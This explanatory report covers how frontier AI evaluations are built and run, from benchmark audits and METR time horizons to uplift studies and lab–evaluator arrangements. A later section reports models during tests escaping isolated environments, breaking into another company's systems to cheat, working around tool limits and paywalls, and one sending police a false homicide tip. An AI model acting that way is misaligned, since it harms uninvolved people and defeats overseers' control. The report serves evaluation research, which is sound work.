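| Benchmark | Questions before audit | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
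| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The HLE-Physics result is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the rise comes from dropping questions that the model had failed. The model got about 96 answers right when it scored 47.3% on 202 questions, and about 91 when it scored 78.7% on the remaining 116. The physicists audited only its failures on this benchmark, so any faulty questions it passed still count in its favour.

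CMT-Benchmark is better evidence than CritPt because the physicists kept all but one question, repaired 29, and used the same grader before and after the repairs. On CritPt, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions before the physicists had repaired any of the wording, so most of the gap there probably came from the marking.

### Following one item from skill to marking scheme

Specialists and engineers contribute different things to an evaluation item. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on biology relevant to biosecurity, is a good example. In one of its three tasks, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method.

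Designing an evaluation starts with deciding which skills are worth testing. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, listed the steps someone would take to acquire a hazardous piece of DNA and built tasks based on some of them. It takes a biologist to know which steps are hard enough to stop people. An engineer then checks whether a model can attempt a step on a computer and whether a program can mark the result. The engineer's criteria can skew which steps get tested. Liu and colleagues say the main gap in their coverage is that an agent can do most of the work in their tasks by writing code.

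*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how the AI Security Institute chose its questions before it took its present name in February 2025. Staff asked what they could conclude about a risk if a model always answered correctly. They revised their questions and their account of the risks together, because results from one helped them improve the other.

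To write the robot task, the biologist decides what the robot has to do and what a competent person would need to know beforehand. The engineer provides a command line, the robot maker's simulator and web search, and makes sure they all work.

Many evaluations consist of questions rather than practical tasks, and the writer has to choose a format for them. Multiple choice is easy to mark, but a model can reach the right option by ruling out the others, and with four options it will be right a quarter of the time by guessing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes guessing less likely to succeed by using questions that require every true statement to be picked from a list of 4 to 10. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024. But the model still only has to recognise the facts, while a person planning an experiment has to think of them.

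The Institute therefore relied more on open-ended questions, which call for answers of roughly 100 to 400 words and are also closer to what people ask chatbots. Its writers often produced questions that sounded too much like an exam. To avoid this, a specialist has to imagine who is asking. For example, a layperson's question might contain a common misconception, while an expert's might combine two fields.

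Question writers often miss ambiguity in their own questions, so other specialists should try the questions without seeing the answer key. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists did this with 600 questions. If a key is wrong, good chemists should tend to agree on a different answer. On 414 questions, two or three of the eight answered incorrectly. Their wrong answers differed on 321 of these, which looks like ordinary individual error. The other 93 questions should be rechecked.

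Reviewers from the question writers' own group can miss many faults. For *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), 22 research groups wrote 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering. Each group reviewed its own questions, and a central team checked them again. After testing the models, the organisers took 40 of the questions that models had answered correctly most or least often and gave them to specialists from other groups, without revealing which were easy and which were hard. The specialists flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal. The rate is probably lower among the other 340 questions, because the organisers picked the most suspicious ones, but some faulty questions presumably remain. It is sensible for the engineer to use the scores to find odd questions and for the specialist to decide what is wrong with them.

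Having someone do a practical task from start to finish can reveal problems with it. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests models on the work of consultants, bankers and lawyers. Experts who had not helped write or review the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, which exposed minor problems in 10%.

Liu and colleagues also tested their robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the programs, and a person passed back any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than in the simulator, probably because it didn't always check its own work there. These results show that the skill carries over to a real robot, but three attempts by one model can't establish how well the simulated score predicts laboratory work in general.

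The marking scheme for the robot task awards partial credit for steps such as calculating the right volumes and carrying out the right transfers and incubation. The biologist knows which mistakes would ruin the experiment, and the engineer writes a program that detects them.

Written answers are harder to mark. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend describing what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, since partial credit can show that a model is getting close. The question also has to match the marking scheme, so if the scheme requires two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. The Institute typically had people or models answer each question, then revised the question, and repeated this process two or three times.

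A scheme should also list serious errors, as in the biology test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Otherwise a model could mention every required point, add advice that would spoil the experiment, and still get full marks. Having several experts mark the same answers is useful because disagreement may mean that the scheme is vague or that one of them is marking badly. The Institute used a language model for most of the marking and had experts check a sample.

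### What an expert baseline measures

A score of 60% on the robot task is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. To measure human performance, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming. They checked résumés, banned AI assistance and used screenshots to enforce the ban. Each participant had up to five hours per task and received $200 for finishing it. The work took 175 hours in total.

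The experts averaged 20% on the robot task, 33% on designing DNA fragments and 22% on a third task more directly related to misuse. Every model that Liu and colleagues could score beat the median expert on all the tasks it didn't refuse. The lowest model average on the robot task was 51%.

The experts' mistakes help explain these scores. Some were biological, such as ruling out a suitable stretch of DNA too early, and others were errors in program logic. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing Python. They also suspect that participants would have done better with feedback after their first task. So people, like models, can have an elicitation gap. The result is good evidence that models beat biologists who work alone, in code, for an afternoon, but weaker evidence that they beat biologists working in their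 usual way.

Pay can also affect the quality of people's work. Someone who used the full five hours earned $40 an hour, which may be too little to get a specialist's best work. The Institute found that paying a bonus for each correct answer could backfire, because some people typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. Before large experiments, its staff asked colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme.

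The right people to test depend on the claim. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do, while novices with little time are closer to a typical user without the model. *LLM Novice Uplift* gave its experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use anything except AI or colleagues. That is a fair comparison with a model answering alone, but people in a real laboratory can ask colleagues for help. The Institute found it useful to agree on the baseline in advance with the people who would use the results, so that everyone knew whether beating it would be concerning.

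### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizons depend on a different kind of baseline, which records how long experts take. For most of its tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

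METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for its chance of success on a task of length *t*, which has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

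A model with a 4-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for half a day, because METR's contractors start without knowing the project and probably take longer than someone who works on it every day. The model's chance of success on a particular 4-hour task may also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

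The human times also contain errors. If a third person gives up on the two-hour task after ten hours, METR's estimate stays at two hours, although the task is evidently harder than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the tasks similarly moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

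The time a task takes a human also doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

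### Why METR has so few long tasks

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, says the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks.

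Such guesses can be quite inaccurate. For 96 tasks in *APEX-Agents*, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, about 24% more than the 1.37 hours that new experts later took. The statistical method also matters more when there is little data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

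Critics argued in April 2026 that METR's confidence intervals were too wide to separate models of obviously different ability, and that METR could afford to add long tasks to narrow them. Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of the short tasks, so those didn't help.

METR researchers agreed that the shortage was a real problem and said they were working on it, but that money wasn't the only obstacle. Their existing human baselines had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained, so it's hard to turn into a fair test. METR had also worked with the research group Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a set of long tasks in which a model rebuilds an existing program. These tasks were less like the rest of the suite than METR wanted, and models could do many of them before the set was finished.

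Long baselines are expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Failed attempts could explain the seemingly high rate of more than $300 an hour. If half the attempts failed and METR paid $150 an hour for all of them, it would need 200 attempts and spend $960,000.

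In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones, with estimated human times, so timing people is still difficult.

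The update also covers work that is hard to score. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. That result depends on the judgement of METR's own specialists, because no program can decide whether an evaluation design is useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As models master the tasks that programs can mark, evaluators will need more specialist judgement, which is slower than marking by program and easier to dispute.

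### Replacing items that models have mastered

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 100% on the robot task in all ten runs. The task can still separate weaker models, but it can't show which of these two is better or whether their successors have improved. Evaluators should stop using it to compare the best models.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present a simple model of this process. A benchmark's ability to distinguish the leading models is

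B = the sum over all items of ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models, *ω* is the item's importance, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 according to how far developers or models have already seen the item or trained for it. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty equals ability. An item that is far too easy or far too hard contributes almost nothing.

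Esposito and Zhang don't specify *φ*, but a common choice in the theory of exams is p × (1 − p), where *p* is the chance of passing. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items that a model passes 95% of the time and 20 hard ones that it passes half the time. If all the items are equally important and none have leaked, the easy items contribute 3.8 and the hard ones 5.0, so a fifth of the items provide more than half of the information. If the next model passes 99% of the easy items and 90% of the hard ones, the total falls from 8.8 to 2.6. If leaks then halve the value of the remaining items, it falls to 1.3. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current items secret while publishing how the organisers choose writers, test for leaks and retire old items.

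A broken benchmark item can look exactly like a very hard one, because every model fails both. As models improve, a growing share of the unsolved items may be broken, as seems to have happened in HLE-Physics. So benchmarks need experts to clean up old items as well as write new ones.

Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises with its difficulty, and at an increasing rate. They think the hardest items need writers who know their field deeply, understand how AI models fail and can settle answers that other experts dispute. Hiring many more ordinary experts wouldn't help much, because they would mostly produce easy and medium items.

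METR's experience partly supports this. If experts' pay stays the same, timing a 32-hour task costs 16 times as much as timing a 2-hour one. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the cost of timing a task at the limit of the best models' ability will rise eightfold a year. But the cost rises because the work gets longer, not because the experts get rarer. Whether it rises at "an increasing rate" also depends on the units, and Esposito and Zhang don't say which they mean. The cost rises at a constant rate with each added hour of task length, but at an increasing rate with each doubling of the horizon.

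Some hard items are fairly cheap. In MirrorCode, the existing program supplies the right answer, and marking is automatic for the robot task, even though most of the experts did badly on it. The assumption that hard items are expensive is more plausible for work that only a specialist can judge, such as an unusual diagnosis or a legal question without precedent.

The direct evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. Structured AI work generally paid these people more per hour than they said their main jobs did. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is consistent with a rising cost, but comparing two groups can't show that the rise is accelerating. The data cover AI training work as well as evaluation, so they don't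 isolate the cost of writing a benchmark item.

The data come from micro1, a company that recruits experts and supplies their work to AI developers. It benefits if customers believe the best experts are scarce and worth a high price. Its figures may be accurate, but they cover pay in only one seller's market. Independent data on the cost of writing and checking hard benchmark items would be a much better test.

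## Knowledge of how models are deployed

A well-written task can still give misleading results if the test conditions differ from those in which people will use the model. So someone on the team has to know how people use it, or how they soon will.

### What to find out about a product

Evaluators need to know which tools the model has and what it is allowed to do with them. An assistant that can read a mailbox but needs approval to send email is a different product from one that can send it without approval, even though both use the same email tool. Approval steps can also spoil a test, because if the model asks for permission and the test program never responds, the run stalls and looks like a failure.

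Evaluators should also find out how users correct the model. Many benchmarks score the response to a single instruction, but an office worker can tell the model that it has misunderstood. Suppose a model answers 60% of requests correctly the first time, the user notices half of the wrong answers, and three quarters of corrections work. The user then gets the right answer 75% of the time. If the user knows less about the subject and notices only a tenth of the errors, the figure is 63%. Unnoticed errors, which occur in 20% of requests in the first case and 36% in the second, are worth reporting separately because they usually do more damage than errors the user catches.

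Safeguards include the model's own refusals, filters that block requests and staff who close accounts. They should be on in a test of what ordinary customers will get, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes turning them off as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. The developer then needs another test of how well the safeguards work. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it, unless the company closes the account first.

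Finally, evaluators need a realistic idea of how much users will spend on a task. Models scored much higher on AISI's cybersecurity tests with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If tokens cost $10 per million, those budgets come to $500 and $25. A company might pay $500 for a repair that would take a programmer two days, but few people would pay that much for help with an email.

### One model, three tests

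Suppose a company's website uses the faulty Django log-in code. An evaluator wants to know what an office worker, a programming team and a petty criminal could each do with access to the same model.

| | Office assistant | Unattended coding agent | Hostile user with limited skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain a complaint about slow log-ins and draft a reply | Repair the log-in function overnight | Break into a copy of the site that has a known security hole |
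| Tools and permissions | Reads email and documents, needs approval to send | Edits code and runs tests, can't release the change | A chat product, plus free hacking tools on the user's own computer |
| Correction | The user can reply several times | None until morning | The user can paste in error messages but may not understand them |
| Safeguards | On | On | On in one version of the test, off in another |
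| Budget | A few cents and ten minutes | $20 and eight hours | A monthly subscription and two weeks |
| Main result | Share of requests that end in a correct reply, and share with an error the user missed | Share of repairs that a reviewer would accept unchanged | Difference in success between people with the model and people without it |

Whether a behavior is useful can depend on how the model is deployed. A model that asks for clarification whenever an instruction is unclear will probably do well as an office assistant, but if it is left to work overnight, it may ask a question at ten in the evening and do nothing until someone answers in the morning.

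An evaluator's own skill can distort a test of what hostile users could do with a model. An expert who writes the prompts will get more out of the model than a beginner would, so the test should use actual beginners. But if another criminal publishes good prompts, beginners can use those. An evaluator with time for both would be safer running the test once with the beginners' own prompts and once with the best prompts in circulation.

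### Turning a threat into a test

The question "Could the model help a criminal?" is too vague to test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how to make such questions specific. According to the guide, every actor already has some of what they need to cause harm, such as money, training, equipment or accomplices, and a model may supply some of what they lack. The evaluator's job is to find out how much closer the model brings a particular actor to causing that harm.

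For the petty criminal, an evaluator following the guide might write:

- *Outcome:* the criminal gets into customer accounts on a small company's website.
- *Actor and existing resources:* someone with no training in programming, who has a laptop, free hacking tools, web search and two weeks.
- *Obstacle the model removes:* the criminal can read a public description of a security hole but can't turn it into a working attack.
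- *Change in outcome:* the share of such people who get in within two weeks, and how long they take.
- *What still stands in the way:* the criminal has to find a site with that hole, avoid detection and make money from the accounts.
- *Use in defence:* the company's staff might use the same model to find and close the hole first.

To test whether a model helps beginners break into a website, the evaluator should recruit beginners, let half of them use the model, and count how many in each group get into a copy of the site. A quiz about security terms doesn't test what stops beginners from getting in. Letting the model attack the site alone is more informative, but it leaves out the beginner, who may misread good instructions or give up.

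Identifying the obstacle takes the most knowledge of the crime. If most petty criminals can already buy a working attack cheaply but can't sell what they steal, then a model that writes attacks changes little. Reports of real misuse can help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. The people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt at illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's output), involved the Fable or Mythos class. An evaluator could use these cases to write a realistic hostile user, but not to estimate how common each kind of misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable of the cases it had caught.

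An evaluation's result can reverse depending on who uses the model. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work required expert staff, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A trial of the same models would probably have shown no benefit for beginners but might have shown a large one for a well-equipped laboratory.

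CSIS counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens" a constraint on a credible route to harm, but doesn't give a numerical threshold. Evaluators should therefore agree on one with whoever will act on the result before seeing the data.

### Uplift studies

An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They measure uplift as

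U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it.

If 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, U is 3. Testing the model alone helps explain this increase. If it also succeeds 30% of the time, the people may have only passed on its work. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the combined performance by that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. Here the ratio would be 1, so the people added nothing.

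The ratio is easy to understand, but it can mislead. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a U of 5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that a safety study should be able to detect. But if 30% of people already succeed unaided, U can't exceed 3.3 however good the model is. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. In a small study, the absence of unaided successes could easily be chance. When none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Evaluators should report both success rates along with the ratio.

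Running such a study takes skills closer to those of a clinical researcher than those of an engineer:

- *Recruitment.* Participants should resemble the actor in the threat. Biology students are poor stand-ins for people with no training, and volunteers paid by the hour may give up sooner than a determined criminal.
- *Randomisation.* Chance has to decide who gets the model. If participants choose, the keenest may all choose the model, and their enthusiasm will look like uplift.
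- *Control groups.* The people without the model need their usual tools, or the study will exaggerate uplift. They also have to avoid AI, which is difficult now that search engines put AI answers above their results.
- *Training.* People who have never used the model may get little from it on the first day. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying their training, tools and opportunities for repeated use, to see which conditions produce the most uplift.

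The participants can't carry out a real attack, so they do a safe task that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that performance on the safe task predicts performance on similar tasks, and give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a strong enough prediction. That threshold seems low for a decision about catastrophic risk, since the safe task could leave up to three quarters of the variation in performance on the similar tasks unexplained.

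### What happened when METR tested programmers

The best-known uplift study is about ordinary work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. This design compares each programmer's work with and without AI, so it needs fewer people than a study with two separate groups.

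The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved about 20%. So evaluators can't replace an uplift study with a survey, even when the participants are experts in the work.

The 19% figure is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that more recent models seemed to speed programmers up materially, and that the study design had stopped working reliably.

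Some programmers refused to take part in METR's study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the study, METR will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

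The other problem is that many programmers now run several agents at once. A programmer who takes 40 minutes per task by hand might run three agents on three tasks and finish them all in an hour. Each task then takes 60 minutes instead of 40, which looks like a 50% slowdown, but the programmer finishes twice as much work per hour.

METR is exploring alternatives, such as using AI to analyse transcripts of coding agents. This removes the first problem, because nobody has to give up AI. But without a control group, someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates.

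### Writing a protocol and doing the experiment

Two biology studies that CSIS describes seem to disagree. In one, people without expertise tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet. In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage process.

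Odds differ from probability. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the model group did. If 50% of the internet group did, it would mean 82%. The effect is large in both cases, but well under 4.7 times as many people succeed.

The laboratory result is better evidence of what beginners can do, because a written protocol doesn't supply materials or manual skill. But it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If 5% of beginners complete the process without AI, a study needs about 160 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, the standard Vaccaro and colleagues propose. A trial of 153 is roughly that size. Detecting a doubling with the same reliability would take more than 1,400 people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up a non-significant result with an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data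 are precise enough to exclude an effect of meaningful size.

Such trials also go out of date quickly. A large one can take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers may release several better models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running new trials mainly as spot checks or when the prediction is alarming. This could eventually save a lot of money, but they also say that existing studies are too small, often lack control groups and use incompatible methods, so there is little good data to fit the formula to yet.

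### When a realistic test reaches real people

The most realistic test of an agent would give it the same internet access that users will give it. In 2026, developers and evaluators learned how risky this can be.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. According to CSIS, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Nine days later, Anthropic said that its models had also got into real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

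Anthropic eventually found four such incidents. In each, the evaluators had incorrectly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection, and found nothing else as serious. Checking the network connection before the test would have taken far less work, but it requires someone who knows how the partner built the environment.

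Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a challenge in which Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The AI Security Institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Internet access is no longer standard in the Institute's cybersecurity tests.

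Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups less dramatic cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false homicide tip that began "I may have information regarding this case".

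Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor its agents. That seems a reasonable precaution, since a false police tip wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part in a test, but the suspension also has a drawback for evaluation.

The drawback is small for the Django repair, which needs little beyond the code and its tests, but much larger for an agent that does research on the web. Live websites change, contradict one another, block automated visitors and reject badly completed forms, and an agent's ability to cope with this is much of what the evaluator wants to measure. A saved copy of the web contains only the pages that somebody thought to save. If an agent tries 20 pages and each has a 95% chance of being in the copy, it has only a 36% chance of finding them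 all. Some of its failures will then be caused by missing pages, and the evaluator will have to identify these from the transcripts.

Closed tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. A simulated company network may have no staff watching for intruders, so an attack that works there might fail against a real company. An obviously artificial website may help a model recognise that it is being tested. METR is considering highly realistic simulations for studying how models behave, but says it is unclear whether they will be feasible.

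One compromise is to let agents read live pages but require a person to approve anything they send. This would probably have stopped the police tip. It wouldn't have stopped everything in Anthropic's report, because an agent can access paywalled data or get around the limits of a fetching tool while appearing only to read pages. Evaluators would have to monitor what the agent requests as well as what it submits.

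*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic built to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators have to score the runs it ends carefully, because counting them as ordinary failures would give a model that was stopped halfway through a successful attack the same score as one that had no idea how to begin.

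## How AI labs and independent evaluators divide the work

Developers know their own models best, but outside evaluators can compare models from several companies and have less reason to want a reassuring result. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models during testing shows why it helps to have both. The first search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August 2026 while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Only Anthropic had the transcripts, but it might not have noticed the missed ones so soon without preparing material for an outside evaluator.

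### Who knows what

A developer knows what data it trained a model on and which abilities it tried to strengthen or suppress. It has the weights, versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and *checkpoints*, which are copies saved during training. It can also see how customers and its own staff use the model, which helps it design realistic tests.

But the developer also wants to release its product, and it usually sets the terms for outside testing. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and which results become public.

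Independent evaluators can use the same methods to study competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. These companies would be very unlikely to let one another's staff examine those agents, so an outsider had to make the comparison.

A government institute can also draw on secret information. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that describing a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive knowledge of who might cause the harm and how. For example, the police may know which step usually stops petty criminals who try to break into websites. A developer would have to guess this from published cases and the misuse it has detected.

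### How a developer tests its own models

Anthropic's staff run tests and examine the transcripts, often with Claude's help. An outside partner built the cybersecurity tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes testing safeguards and *red-teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic expects Accenture to contribute knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a research lab may lack.

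Anthropic then combines the results into an argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing).
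- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic hasn't discovered, is very unlikely.
- Anthropic is likely to be able to mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.

The claim about covert capabilities depends on elicitation, since a poorly elicited model would also appear to lack them. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes, that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

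Anthropic considers itself only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from severe, general misalignment that it hasn't discovered. Its case therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent, which is hard to establish by testing.

### How the UK institute rations its experts

A government institute can't give every model its most thorough tests. UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers:

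| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days for the tests, 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, reading of selected successes and failures, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift studies | Several weeks |

Worrying or surprising results at one tier lead to more intensive tests at the next. Even at the light tier, specialists write the marking schemes, and their marks help calibrate the automatic grader. At the higher tiers, they question the model themselves, either about particular steps in a crime or with an open-ended goal such as making a lot of money. This takes so much of their time that they usually test each scenario only once.

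The scheme saves expert time, but a model may never reach the experts if the light automated tests underestimate it. Suppose these tests flag 70% of models that have some dangerous ability, and the experts' standard tests then confirm 90% of those. UK AISI would catch only 63% of the dangerous models, compared with 90% if its experts tested them all. UK AISI considered it an open question how well results at one tier predict those at the next.

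The Institute also thought the science was too new for independent evaluators to certify a model as safe, but it can publish findings that embarrass a developer. In August 2026, it reported how Claude Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. On October 23, Anthropic published its own analysis of the model's behaviour alongside an independent report. Readers could compare two accounts of the same runs, which is unusual.

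### What METR measured and what OpenAI told it

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max separates METR's measurements from OpenAI's statements unusually clearly. METR assessed whether this model, or OpenAI models developed over the following six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could obtain computers and money and keep running without human help. It did not assess other risks, such as help with weapons, or whether the model was aligned.

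The estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fitted the existing trend. METR then looked for ways in which this could be a serious underestimate. Besides examining cheating and faulty tasks, as described earlier, METR did the following:

- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.
- It tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold that automatically shortened the record. In preliminary tests both did worse than METR's own, with the model's horizon in Codex below an hour.
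- It gave the model two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, although one attempt made notably more progress than GPT-5 had.
- It calculated the score of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, so the tasks still left room for a better model to score higher.

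METR then projected OpenAI's progress to April 2026, using a pessimistic estimate of the growth rate and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally for 60 days. The worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR rounded up generously to a limit of 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour model would be too unreliable to cause either of the harms it was considering, partly because agents tend to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks.

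Testing alone couldn't settle some of the questions, so METR sent OpenAI a list of them. It had introduced this kind of checklist in its GPT-5 evaluation, where, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the results weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the evidence on each question came from both organisations:

| Question | METR's own evidence | OpenAI's statement |
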